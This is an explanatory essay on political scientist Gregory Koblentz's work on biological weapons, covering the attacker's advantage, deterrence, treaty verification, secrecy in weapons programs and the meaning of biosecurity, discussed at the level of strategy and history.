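# Gregory Koblentz on biological weapons and biosecurity

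## Koblentz's work and the attacker's advantage in biological warfare

Gregory Koblentz is a political scientist who studies who wants biological weapons, how these weapons affect relations between states, and what governments can do about them. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2004 and joined George Mason University in Virginia in 2007. According to the university's *Gregory Koblentz* profile, he was deputy director of its Biodefense Graduate Program until 2015 and has directed it since; the program's newsletter, the Pandora Report (2026), still listed him as director in April 2026. His first major article on the subject, *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004), appeared in the journal *International Security* while he was finishing a dissertation of the same name. It grew into the book *Living Weapons* (2009), and the article "Biosecurity Reconsidered" followed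 in 2010. Since then he has written on why rulers acquire chemical and biological weapons (2013), on the oversight of risky research (2014 and 2023) and, with colleagues, on the world's high-containment laboratories, which are built to handle dangerous pathogens (2021 and 2023).

Koblentz began studying biological weapons at a time of alarm about them. The 1990s had brought revelations about large Soviet and Iraqi programs, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American media outlets and Senate offices, killing five people. Most earlier studies had focused on how many people a biological attack could kill. Koblentz applied theories that scholars had developed for tanks and nuclear missiles to biological weapons. Much of his analysis, including his later arguments about deterrence and secrecy, depends on the claim that biological warfare favors the attacker.

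### The weapons, the treaty and the labels

A biological weapon is a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) or a toxin (a poison made by a living thing) prepared for hostile use. Unlike toxins, pathogens multiply inside the victim.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. It does not ban research, and it lets states develop and produce the same agents for protective, prophylactic (disease-preventing) or other peaceful purposes. As Koblentz points out, the treaty leaves those terms undefined and has no inspection system. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons, and most of its signatories kept the right to retaliate in kind.

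The undefined terms matter because biotechnology is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for peaceful or hostile ends. A vaccine maker and a weapons program need much the same equipment and skills. In the book, Koblentz prefers the word "multiuse" because it counts defensive work as a separate use. In a passage quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Discombobulation* (2009), he explains that civilian institutions now do more defensive research while armed forces take an interest in biotechnology for energy, materials and medicine, blurring the old line between civilian and military work.

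Koblentz also dislikes the common labels "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) and "chem-bio". In Rorotoko's *Living Weapons* feature (2009), written for general readers, he argues that both terms obscure what is distinctive about biological weapons. Because these weapons consist of living organisms or come from them, there are many to choose from, a small amount can do great harm, and a weapons program looks much like medical research. An official who groups them with nuclear warheads or nerve gas will tend to assume that policies that worked for those weapons will also work for biological ones.

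The book opens with three paradoxes. Biological weapons are widely feared, yet states and terrorists have rarely used them. They were the first class of weapon that a treaty banned completely, yet they spread to more countries after the ban than before it. People call them "the poor man's atomic bomb", although they cannot deter an enemy as nuclear weapons can.

Koblentz's claim that biological weapons are spreading has the weakest evidence. His 2004 article cites a count by the auditors of the U.S. Congress in which the number of states suspected of developing these weapons rose from four in 1972 to thirteen three decades later. Such suspicions can be mistaken. The State Department listed Iraq as a treaty violator in 2002, but Arnold and Mauroni (2026) recall in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that the war the following year revealed no unconventional weapons there. Earlier, Western governments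 had underestimated the Soviet program until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The number of states developing these weapons probably did rise, but the figure of thirteen is less reliable.

### Why the attacker has the edge

Scholars of war use the term "offense-defense balance" to compare what an attacker must spend with what the defender must spend to counter the attack. If one dollar of defense forces the attacker to spend three more, the balance favors the defender. Koblentz argues that in biological warfare it "strongly favors the attacker", and he gives four reasons.

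One source of the attacker's advantage is the potency of biological weapons. Because a pathogen multiplies in its host, a small quantity can make many people ill. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the U.S. Congress, estimated that a single attack could cause 3 million casualties in the worst case. Another source is the diversity of agents. About thirty pathogens with the properties of a mass-casualty weapon appear in the open literature, and most national programs worked on ten to fifteen. Most vaccines and tests work against only one agent, so the defender has to prepare for every agent the attacker might choose.

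An attacker can also achieve surprise easily, because attacks are difficult to detect and the first symptoms of most of these diseases resemble those of ordinary illness. A government may not realize for days that it has been attacked. Finally, defense is hard. When Koblentz wrote, licensed vaccines existed for only two of the most dangerous agents, and no detector could give warning in real time. He saw more promise in buildings with filtered, pressurized air, which protect continuously against any agent, but their expense kept them rare outside the military.

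Koblentz compares the time and money needed for attack and defense. A new vaccine against a biological weapon took eight to ten years to develop and cost $300–400 million. Turning a pathogen into a weapon took two to three years, so the defender needed roughly three to five times as long. The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 1991 that Iraq's entire biological program cost $100–200 million, so a single vaccine cost one and a half to four times as much as the program it might have to counter. Vaccinating people takes further time and money. The Pentagon had spent more than $250 million over six years on vaccinating its forces against anthrax, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members, about 3.5 percent, had completed the course.

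Koblentz himself calls these comparisons "somewhat crude", and they are now more than twenty years old. One of them, from a 1969 United Nations study, put the cost of one civilian casualty per square kilometer at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. It hardly counts as evidence because, as Koblentz notes, nobody knows how the study's experts arrived at the numbers. The other comparisons are between unlike things. A vaccine, once developed, protects against every later attack with that agent, and often against the natural disease too, while a weapons budget shows only what a government spent, not what it got. Japan ran the largest biological program of its era in the 1930s and 1940s, but by Koblentz's own account in *Living Weapons*, its scientists never overcame important technical hurdles. Such failures should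 count as part of the cost of offense, which makes offense more expensive than the 2004 figures suggest.

Sprinkel (2015), in a review of *Living Weapons* for the national-security site Lawfare, asked how two of its claims fit together. Koblentz maintains that defenses are too costly and too numerous to be efficient, but also that the attacker must have surprise, because a defender who knows what is coming can blunt the attack. Sprinkel asked why the attacker would need surprise if defense is hopeless.

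Sprinkel suspects that it is a matter of degree, and that a familiar agent such as anthrax is easier to defend against than a new one. That seems right, and the 2004 article offers material for a fuller reply. In it, Koblentz lists what a defender needs for a vaccine to help: knowledge of whom to protect and against which agent, the vaccine itself, and time to give it. Protecting particular people against a particular agent is quite feasible, but protecting everyone against everything is close to impossible, and an attacker uses surprise to keep the defender from knowing which agent and which people. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States knew enough about Iraq's main agents to immunize part of its force. In December 2002, with a second war against Iraq approaching, it launched a smallpox vaccination campaign. By late 2003, months after the invasion, the military part had reached more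 than 500,000 soldiers and health workers, but the civilian part had reached fewer than 40,000 of a planned 440,000 people.

So the two claims are consistent, but the attacker's advantage is then largely one of information, and a defector or a well-placed spy can take much of it away. Koblentz accepts this and calls the reliance on surprise the weapons' "Achilles' heel". "Strongly favors the attacker" therefore applies to a defender without warning, and the balance may be quite different for a forewarned army.

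### Do faster vaccines change the ratio?

In 2004, Koblentz left open whether the revolution in biotechnology would strengthen the defender or let attackers keep their advantage. The best evidence for the defender came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when regulators authorized the first vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the genome of the virus. This reverses the earlier comparison of development times, since eleven months is well under the two to three years that Koblentz allowed for making a weapon.

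But a weapons program runs in secret before the attack and has no deadline, while a vaccine developer starts only when someone recognizes the disease. The defender then has to outpace the outbreak, and an agent that does not pass from person to person does most of its harm within days or weeks of its release. A new vaccine can do far more against a contagious disease that spreads for months. Even then eleven months is slow, as Hatchett (2025) says of the COVID-19 vaccines in *Can we beat the next pandemic in 100 days?*. Richard Hatchett heads the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development and wants to cut the time to a hundred days.

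A 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, showed how much progress that effort has made. Less than two weeks passed between the estimated date of the first case and the first report to the World Health Organization, according to CEPI's *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026), compared with three months in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 and one month for COVID-19. Faster reporting helps a defender who depends on early warning, but CEPI also found that only some of the capabilities needed for a fast response were in place, and that speed in one part of the system is not enough. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) had described global readiness as increasingly fragile.

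The attacker's cost advantage has changed less than its speed advantage. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reassessed the balance between attack and defense in August 2025, and Turner (2025) summarizes their findings in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Four of their five asymmetries favor the attacker. Pathogens spread faster than vaccines reach people, attack is cheap and defense expensive, there are too many possible agents to prepare for, and an attacker can fail and try again while a defender must succeed every time. Only better access to money, laboratories and open science favors the defender. Parts of this analysis are less precise than Koblentz's. The RAND paper starts from more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while he counted about thirty that would suit a weapon, and a state does face consequences if its secret program is exposed.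 But the two analyses agree on cost.

The newest tools seem likely to help both attackers and defenders. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that artificial intelligence creates new risks from attackers, but also sees "extraordinary promise for defense" in the same capabilities, such as spotting unusual patterns of disease early. So far, faster vaccines seem to have shortened the period in which a contagious weapon could do the most harm, without making it cheap to defend a population that has had no warning. Something that works against any agent, such as clean indoor air, would do more to reduce the attacker's advantage than another fast vaccine, because the attacker would gain much less from having many agents to choose from.

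### Who would want such a weapon?

Because biological weapons favor the attacker, Koblentz expects them to appeal mainly to "dissatisfied" actors, meaning states that would use force to change the existing order, and a small number of terrorist groups. He gives three reasons why they would appeal to such states. First, the weapons are illegal, and a government content with its position has more to lose by breaking the law and alienating its allies. Second, they depend on surprise, which usually only an aggressor can achieve. Third, they leave property intact, so an expansionist state could seize cities and factories undamaged.

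Koblentz infers this from the properties of the weapons, because secrecy hides most of the decisions. The historical record only partly supports his thesis. As support, he observes that in every twentieth-century war with lethal chemical weapons, the side that began the fighting used them first, but his own objection to the label "chem-bio" weakens the use of chemical weapons as evidence about biological ones. Nazi Germany was as dissatisfied as any state, yet it did very little offensive biological work because Hitler had forbidden it, while Britain and the United States built weapons out of fear of a German program that barely existed. Koblentz also notes that virtually all the nuclear powers developed biological weapons at some point, and several of those states were leading supporters of the existing order. The thesis fits better after 1972, once the treaty had given law-abiding states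 more reason to avoid the weapons. Even then, it does not fit South Africa's apartheid government well, since that government used its program against domestic opponents. Koblentz's later work on regime security deals with cases of that kind.

Others argue that there is little reason to want these weapons. The strategist Thomas Schelling called them "ridiculous weapons" that nobody would care to own even if the other side did. When President Richard Nixon gave up the American arsenal in 1969, the government publicly argued that the weapons had unpredictable effects and little military value. Much policy depends on whether this view is right. Supporters of a stronger BWC concede that inspectors would probably miss many violations, but argue that even a small risk of exposure will deter a state from cheating to get a useless weapon. That argument is much weaker if the weapon is useful.

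Koblentz answers that the Americans based their decision on their own situation. They already had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces, to which a biological arsenal added little, and they renounced it partly because they feared that a cheap and destructive weapon would spread to others. The Soviet Union drew the opposite conclusion and expanded its program soon afterwards. Koblentz concedes that delayed effects and dependence on the weather make biological weapons a poor choice on the front line. He thinks their greatest military value is against the rear bases and supply networks that a distant power relies on when it intervenes in a region. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all developed weapons and doctrines for that purpose.

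Doctrine shows that planners took the idea seriously, which refutes Schelling's "nobody", but it does not show that the idea would have worked. The only confirmed large-scale use of biological weapons in the twentieth century was Japan's campaign in China. Koblentz reports that it caused widespread epidemics, made Japanese troops ill as well, and brought no significant advantage over the Chinese forces. Japan's methods were primitive by later standards, so this is weak evidence about what a modern program could do, but no state has supplied better evidence. Interest in biological warfare has continued. Arnold and Mauroni wrote in August 2026 that China's military is fundamentally rethinking it. Their main complaint, however, is about policy that starts from what a technology might make possible instead of from what states are doing. Some of the same criticism applies to an argument that infers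 who is likely to acquire a weapon from the weapon's properties.

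## Deterrence, and the effects of secrecy on inspection, oversight and intelligence

Koblentz accepts that a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb under the right conditions, but he denies that the political effects would be similar. He argues that a weapon that suits an aggressor may be of little use to a state that has to wait for its enemy to strike first. This is his objection to the idea of "the poor man's atomic bomb", which is that a weak state might, for a fraction of the price, buy the safety that strong states get from nuclear weapons.

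### Why a biological arsenal makes a poor deterrent

Strategic deterrence means preventing an attack through an assured ability to inflict unacceptable damage in return. A state has to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and its enemy has to know this in advance. Nuclear arsenals can meet that standard because the weapons are reliable, nobody has an effective defense against them, and some would survive a first strike.

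Koblentz argues that biological weapons cannot offer an "assured" capability. Scientists can predict the effects of a nuclear explosion from physics and long experience of testing, but the effects of a biological attack are delayed, variable and hard to predict. An aggressor can reduce the uncertainty by choosing when and where to attack, but a retaliating state may not have that choice. It also cannot learn much from testing, since a realistic test would mean experimenting on large numbers of people.

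Defenses make the effect of retaliation even less certain. Vaccines, masks and drugs can limit the harm from a biological attack, and a government need not keep all of them at full readiness. As long as it could use them, its enemy cannot be sure that retaliation would do unacceptable damage. The attacker's usual advantage is little help to a retaliating state, because its enemy has just started a war and expects a reply.

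Biological weapons depend on surprise, and therefore on secrecy, because defenses against them exist. But to make a deterrent threat credible, a government would have to reveal something about its agents and how it would deliver them, and the more it revealed, the better its enemy could prepare. It would also be admitting to a breach of international law. The superpowers could display their missiles during the Cold War because seeing a missile did not help anyone stop it. Secrecy is hard to maintain. Senior officials defected from the Soviet program in 1989 and 1992, and the head of Iraq's weapons programs fled to Jordan in 1995.

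Iraq came close to building such a deterrent during the 1991 Gulf War, when it kept a reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had authority to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. But neither Israel nor the United States knew about the reserve until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995, so it cannot have deterred either of them. Koblentz reports a similar mistake by North Korea, which behaved aggressively in the late 1960s, apparently believing that its new chemical and biological weapons would restrain the United States. The Americans did not know about the weapons and reacted forcefully.

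Susan Martin argued nearly the reverse in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2002. She thinks biological weapons are poorly suited to the battlefield and that states want them as deterrents. With them, even a small state could protect its vital interests and keep a great power from intervening. Because they are easier to acquire than nuclear weapons, she expected a "biological revolution" to reach more countries than the nuclear one and change international politics more deeply. She grants that the effects are less certain than those of a nuclear attack, but thinks the possible destruction is great enough to make up for that.

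Koblentz and Martin disagree mainly about how certain retaliation has to be to deter. Koblentz's standard, "assured" retaliation, is that of the Cold War, when each superpower had to deter an equal. It may be too strict for a great power deciding whether to intervene in a distant quarrel, which has much less at stake and might well be deterred by a small chance of losing a city. Koblentz concedes that biological weapons might work as an in-kind deterrent, discouraging a biological attack by threatening one in return, and that they might add something to a state's general deterrence. But he does not accept Martin's conclusion that their spread would make the world more stable.

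The 2003 invasion of Iraq is probably the best available test, and it raises problems for both Martin and Koblentz. American intelligence agencies believed, wrongly, that Iraq had stocks of biological agents and a program larger and more advanced than in 1991. Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, yet the United States invaded anyway. This counts against Martin's thesis, although her strongest case remains untested because Iraq had no missile that could reach an American city. But secrecy cannot explain why deterrence failed, since the Americans thought they knew about the weapons. If Koblentz is right about that case, his points about uncertain effects and available defenses must explain the failure. According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, Richard Nixon had also concluded by 1969 that biological weapons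 were unreliable strategic deterrents, and he hoped that giving them up would soften criticism of American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

### The 2015 debate on "winter-safe deterrence"

The question came up again in March 2015, when Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote about nuclear war in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum 2015) starts from studies of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. By one estimate, a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred nuclear weapons would put two billion people at risk of starvation. Baum proposed limiting the world to about 50 nuclear weapons, when it had 16,000. Because governments would not disarm that far without another deterrent, he looked for one that could not cause a global catastrophe. Non-contagious biological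 weapons were among the most promising candidates on his list, because they threaten whole populations, frighten people more than their physical effects would justify, and do most of their harm locally.

In *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Koblentz (2015) set aside the moral and legal objections to "a global biological arms race" and attacked its strategic logic. He repeated his three points from 2004, on uncertain effects, defenses and secrecy. His second contribution, nine days later, was titled "Physics Favors Deterrence; Biology Doesn't". According to the Pandora Report's *New from the Biodefense Faculty* (2015), his George Mason colleague Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote two replies, and three other specialists took part. One of them, the medical historian Martin Furmanski, compared biological deterrence to bringing a knife to a gunfight.

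Baum had stated much of Koblentz's case himself. He wrote that civil defense gives the advantage to surprise first strikes, because the attacker would expect retaliation, and that this makes war more likely. He suggested that a state could announce that it had biological weapons without saying which ones, so the enemy would not know what to prepare for. The state would then not have to reveal the details that Koblentz thinks a credible threat requires. This is the best answer to the secrecy argument in the debate, but Baum admitted that such a vague threat might not be believable.

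Baum later changed his mind. On his *Debate Page* about the controversy, he writes that it produced several reasons why non-contagious biological weapons "are not so promising after all". Koblentz and the other critics clearly won that argument, but it was about whether today's nuclear powers could replace most of their arsenals. These states are rich, and most could mount a serious defense against one another. Martin's case concerns a small state with no nuclear weapons to give up, so Baum's concession does not settle it.

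### Why biological attacks are hard to deter

A state with nuclear weapons might still hope to deter a biological attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Koblentz sees two obstacles, one of which is the number and variety of possible attackers. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than a hundred states could develop biological weapons. Iraq went from research to production in five years, about half the time a nuclear weapon usually takes. With so many potential owners, one of them is more likely to be indifferent to punishment or fail to anticipate it. Koblentz worries most about terrorists in this respect.

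The other obstacle is attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s. It had used harmless strains by mistake, and nobody noticed the releases until the trial of its leaders years later. When Koblentz wrote in 2004, the FBI had still not found the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters.

That investigation drew attention to microbial forensics, the scientific study of a pathogen for clues to its origin. Koblentz and Jonathan Tucker, another specialist on biological weapons, wrote two articles about it, "The Four Faces of Microbial Forensics" (2009) and "Tracing an Attack: The Promise and Pitfalls of Microbial Forensics" (2010). In the anthrax case, genetic analysis helped lead the FBI to Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, whom it named as the culprit in 2008, after his death. But a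 National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the origin of the spores. The FBI took seven years to name Ivins and its conclusion was disputed, so a similar investigation would be too slow and uncertain for a government that needed to retaliate.

Anonymity is probably less of a problem in a war between states, because an aggressor who uses disease to help an invasion reveals himself when his troops arrive. It matters more when the attacker wants only to do harm, or wants someone else to be blamed. Koblentz discusses "catalytic war", a fear from the nuclear age in which a third party secretly provokes two others into fighting. A hostile state or a terrorist group could attack American forces in the Middle East and leave evidence pointing to a neighboring country. Fear of a nuclear catalytic war faded in the 1970s, after the Nonproliferation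 Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and early-warning systems could track missiles and aircraft, but biological weapons have no equivalent of either safeguard.

A government that cannot rely on deterrence may decide to strike first. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some in the administration doubted the intelligence and the legal grounds. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what the administration would say if it spared the plant and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. Koblentz expects this reasoning to apply more strongly to biological weapons. Such strikes depend on good intelligence about buildings that may have an innocent purpose, and governments usually lack it.

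### Could inspectors find a hidden program?

Dual-use technology makes it hard to verify whether a state is keeping its treaty obligations. Koblentz writes that a state with modern biotechnology can do without large special-purpose factories and stockpiles, so inspectors may find no "smoking gun". If they find work with dangerous pathogens, the state can say it is for defense. Inspectors would also have to enter drug companies and biodefense laboratories that have legitimate reasons to keep some secrets, and any rule that protects those secrets also helps a state that is cheating to hide it.

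Yet inspectors did succeed once, in Iraq, where the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked from 1991 to 1998 and established that the country had run an offensive biological weapons program. *Living Weapons* devotes a long case study to UNSCOM's work. According to Sprinkel's review, Koblentz concludes that the conditions behind this success "cast serious doubt" on whether a treaty organization could repeat it. UNSCOM could concentrate on a single country. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had made relief from sanctions depend on its cooperation. Even so, Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. No government would accept such treatment in peacetime merely because it had signed a treaty, and a treaty organization could not watch all its members so closely.

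Marie Chevrier and Elisa Harris, two scholars of the treaty, are among those who think that even a small risk of exposure will deter cheating. Suppose a state gains *B* from a secret arsenal and loses *C* if inspectors expose it, which they do with probability *p*. The state benefits from cheating when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *C*. If *p* is one in ten, the loss must be more than nine times the gain to deter the state. Chevrier and Harris assume that the weapons have little military value, so *B* is close to zero and even a small *p* is enough. Koblentz answers that *B* is large for a dissatisfied state. One might add that *C* is often small for such a state, since it may already be under sanctions and have few friends to lose.

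Koblentz's argument is stronger for the states that matter most, but Iraq also offers his opponents some support. It had no biological weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, so years of inspections and sanctions seem to have persuaded even Saddam Hussein's government to give them up, though that pressure was far greater than any treaty would bring. Despite their disagreement, Koblentz and Chevrier published an article together in 2011 on modernizing the BWC's confidence-building measures, under which states declare their relevant activities each year.

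As of 2026, the BWC still has no inspection system. Talks on a protocol to strengthen the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it was too weak to detect secret programs but so intrusive that it would put commercial and classified information at risk. Koblentz sees the failure as evidence that openness and secrecy are hard to balance. In December 2022 the member states set up a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, before a review conference due no later than 2027.

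### Who controls a secret program?

Secrecy can also hide a program from its own government. In *Living Weapons*, Koblentz treats the Soviet program as a principal-agent problem. The political leadership (the principal) gives a task to the officers and scientists who run the program (the agent), who know more about the work and can use that knowledge to serve their own interests. This happens to some extent wherever experts work for non-experts, but extreme secrecy makes it worse because few outsiders can check the agent's claims.

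The Soviet Union gave its biological program a higher security classification than its nuclear one. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization with a civilian cover. In May 1990, under American and British pressure, President Mikhail Gorbachev issued a secret decree ordering Biopreparat to stop its research, development and testing of weapons. General Yury Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, helped draft the decree and, according to Koblentz, inserted a loophole that allowed funding to continue for everything the organization did. Kalinin then kept the decree from the directors of the institutes, who could therefore act only on orders from headquarters, and those orders never came. The decree mainly led Biopreparat to hide its work better from the Kremlin. Boris Yeltsin had similar trouble when he tried to close what remained of the program.

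It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador, thought that the men at the top "probably did not know everything", but this was an informed guess. A leader under foreign pressure may also find it convenient not to know. Because the Soviet state kept almost everything secret, this case alone cannot show that biological weapons are especially hard to control.

Koblentz strengthens the argument with cases from different political systems. Scientists at the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a small stock of toxins after Nixon ordered all such agents destroyed, and Congress discovered it only in 1975. In South Africa, the managers of the apartheid government's program misled two presidents, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, about its offensive purpose. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the military committee in charge had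 approved large sums for work it did not understand. These cases suggest that secrecy causes trouble in democracies too. They also bear on deterrence, because a leader misled by his own experts may trust his weapons too much or think he can use them undetected.

### Intelligence errors in both directions

Foreign governments know even less. In 1970 a group of American agencies reported that useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling of biological weapons "remains nonexistent". That changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected. Based on what he said, British and American intelligence doubled their estimate of the number of Soviet facilities.

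The United States then misjudged Iraq's biological weapons program twice. Before the 1991 war it missed many of the most important sites, including the main production plant at al-Hakam. In 2003 it overestimated the program. After the invasion, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called two captured trailers the strongest evidence yet that Iraq had been hiding a biological program. Other American and British experts disagreed, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. Because Iraq had deceived them before, analysts may have been too ready to assume that it was still doing so.

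Koblentz concludes that intelligence agencies need human sources, since only an insider can say what a program is for. The Soviet case supports this, but the Iraqi case shows that depending on insiders is dangerous, because an agency with few other sources has little to check their accounts against. Koblentz warned in 2004 that defectors might have passed on false information before the war. Much of the story about mobile weapons plants turned out to have come from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

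Poor intelligence encourages governments to plan for the worst. This can create a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to others. Biological defense is especially prone to this problem. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small production facility, tested Soviet-designed bomblets and planned work on a modified strain of anthrax. The agencies said the work was for defense, but the United States had left some of it out of its yearly declarations to other BWC members. Koblentz warns that, as biodefense programs grow, rivals may take them as a reason to start or continue weapons programs. The Soviet Union seems to have done so, since its program continued partly because officials believed that American biodefense was a cover for a weapons program that the United States had in fact given up.

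## What biosecurity means and who poses biological threats

Expanding biodefense can alarm other governments and gives more people access to dangerous pathogens. Policymakers easily overlook these side effects if they treat war, terrorism, accidents and natural epidemics as separate problems. In *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, Koblentz offers one framework for all four. When he wrote, treating natural disease as a security problem was still fairly new. The United Nations Security Council first discussed a health issue as a threat to international security in January 2000, when it met about AIDS in Africa. Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that in the previous year armed conflict had killed 200,000 people in Africa and AIDS had killed more than 2.2 million.

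### Four meanings of "biosecurity"

Farmers and conservationists were the first to use the word "biosecurity". They meant keeping pests and diseases out of crops and livestock, and later keeping out invasive species. Australia and New Zealand have written this meaning into law. In the late 1990s, fear of terrorism led to the idea of laboratory biosecurity, which means protecting pathogens from loss, theft or deliberate misuse. People often confuse it with biosafety, and some languages have only one word for both. To distinguish them, Koblentz repeats the saying that biosafety protects people from germs, while biosecurity protects germs from people.

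The U.S. government also uses "biosecurity" in another sense, to mean the oversight of dual-use research, and in 2004 it created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on this. In this sense, knowledge and techniques can be dangerous too, because locking up stored pathogens protects less as scientists get better at making them from scratch. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have the broadest definition. It covers accidental and malicious uses of biological agents and biotechnology, and natural outbreaks of new and epidemic diseases.

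Koblentz prefers the broad definition because it gives doctors, biologists and security officials a common subject and makes them compare dangers they would otherwise study separately. His best argument is that reducing one danger can increase another. After 2001 the United States built many laboratories to defend against bioterrorism, which increased the number of people who could steal a pathogen or accidentally release one. An official responsible only for terrorism has little reason to consider the risk of accidents. Some measures also work against several threats at once. Better disease surveillance is his main example, because early detection limits the harm from an outbreak whatever caused it.

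A definition this broad may be too vague to guide anyone. Koblentz quotes the political scientist Roland Paris's complaint about the similarly broad idea of "human security", that "few people have a clear idea of what it means". Walsh (2016), in *Managing Emerging Health Security Threats Since 9/11*, discusses Koblentz's four meanings and objects that under a broad definition each discipline goes back to its own, so animal-health specialists and intelligence analysts, for example, still mean different things. Walsh does much the same, setting aside natural disease to consider only threats that people cause. Koblentz expected the narrower meanings to survive and suggested marking them with adjectives, as in "agricultural biosecurity".

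The more serious objection is that adjectives do not help an official decide what to fund first. Koblentz favors measures that work against the largest number of threats or the most likely ones, though he admits that this is hard to do. His rule also gives little help in choosing between a malaria drug and an anthrax vaccine, since each serves only one purpose.

### The costs of treating disease as a security threat

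A government also has to decide which diseases to treat as security problems. Scholars use the term "securitization" for presenting a problem as a threat so grave that it justifies emergency measures outside normal politics. Christian Enemark, who studies disease and security, adds that the threat must inspire dread, which infectious disease easily does. Andrew Price-Smith, another specialist, would treat a disease as a security problem if, each year, it costs a country at least 1 percent of its economic output, kills at least 1 percent of adults, or severely disables 10 percent of them.

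AIDS is the best case for treating a disease as a security threat. After the Security Council's meeting on AIDS, yearly international spending on the disease in developing countries rose from $1.5 billion in 2000 to $10 billion in 2007, and the head of the UN's AIDS program credited the Council with transforming the response. Yet the predictions that had justified treating AIDS as a security threat mostly did not come true. Scholars had warned that it would weaken African armies and cripple peacekeeping. Soldiers had only slightly higher infection rates than civilians, and UN peacekeeping forces grew from 18,000 to more than 90,000 between 2000 and 2009. Koblentz suggests that the warning was probably a "self-denying prophecy", one that prompts people to prevent what it predicts. That may be true of the epidemic, but the military predictions seem to have been simply wrong.

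The American smallpox vaccination program of 2003 illustrates how securitization can harm public health. The government put public health agencies in charge of vaccinating health workers, but it acted because it was about to invade Iraq, not because medical experts had weighed the vaccine's benefits and risks. As Koblentz notes, the government suspended the program after it had reached fewer than 40,000 civilians, less than a tenth of its target. Unlike soldiers, who could be ordered to take the vaccine, civilian health workers had to be willing to accept its side effects for protection against a disease that no longer existed in nature. One program's failure does not prove that securitization usually harms public health, but public health practitioners had warned that security goals would interfere with their main work.

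Public warnings can also give enemies ideas. American forces in Afghanistan found a memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Milton Leitenberg, a specialist on biological weapons, sees the memo as evidence that the Clinton administration's warnings about bioterrorism in the late 1990s were self-fulfilling. It is unusually direct evidence, but only of why al-Qaeda became interested.

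### A taxonomy of threats

To make the broad definition usable, Koblentz sorts biological threats by their source and by who is most at risk. Other writers had arranged them on a spectrum from natural outbreaks through accidents to deliberate attacks. He objects that this groups states, terrorists and criminals together, although they differ in capability and intention. States are the most capable of causing mass casualties with disease but have the least interest in doing so. Some terrorists have the interest but have not shown the capability, and criminals have almost no interest or capability.

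| Source of threat | Mainly threatens states | Mainly threatens individuals, communities and societies |
|---|---|---|
| States | Cell 1: biological warfare against other states | Cell 2: biological warfare against individuals and opposition groups |
| Nonstate actors | Cell 3a: biological terrorism<br>Cell 3b: dual-use research | Cell 4a: biocrimes, such as murder or extortion<br>Cell 4b: laboratory accidents |
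| Nature | Cell 5: pandemics, especially HIV/AIDS and influenza | Cell 6: endemic and epidemic diseases |

The table does not rank threats by the harm they do. In 2004 infectious diseases caused about a quarter of the world's 58.7 million deaths, while war caused 0.3 percent. Many of the deaths from disease belong in cell 6, because Koblentz considers the link between such diseases and armed conflict unproven. He also means the table only to describe prevailing opinion, so HIV/AIDS is in cell 5, as a threat to states, even though he reports little evidence that it has been one.

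The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people, are hard to classify because Koblentz defines terrorists by their wish for political change and criminals by their wish for personal gain, and nobody knows for certain what the sender wanted. He discusses the letters under terrorism. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, and said one of his motives was frustration with the vaccines' slow development. Koblentz adds that Ivins may have meant to warn the country that it needed better defenses. The letters would belong in cell 4a if Ivins acted out of frustration about his own work, and in cell 3a if he meant to warn the country.

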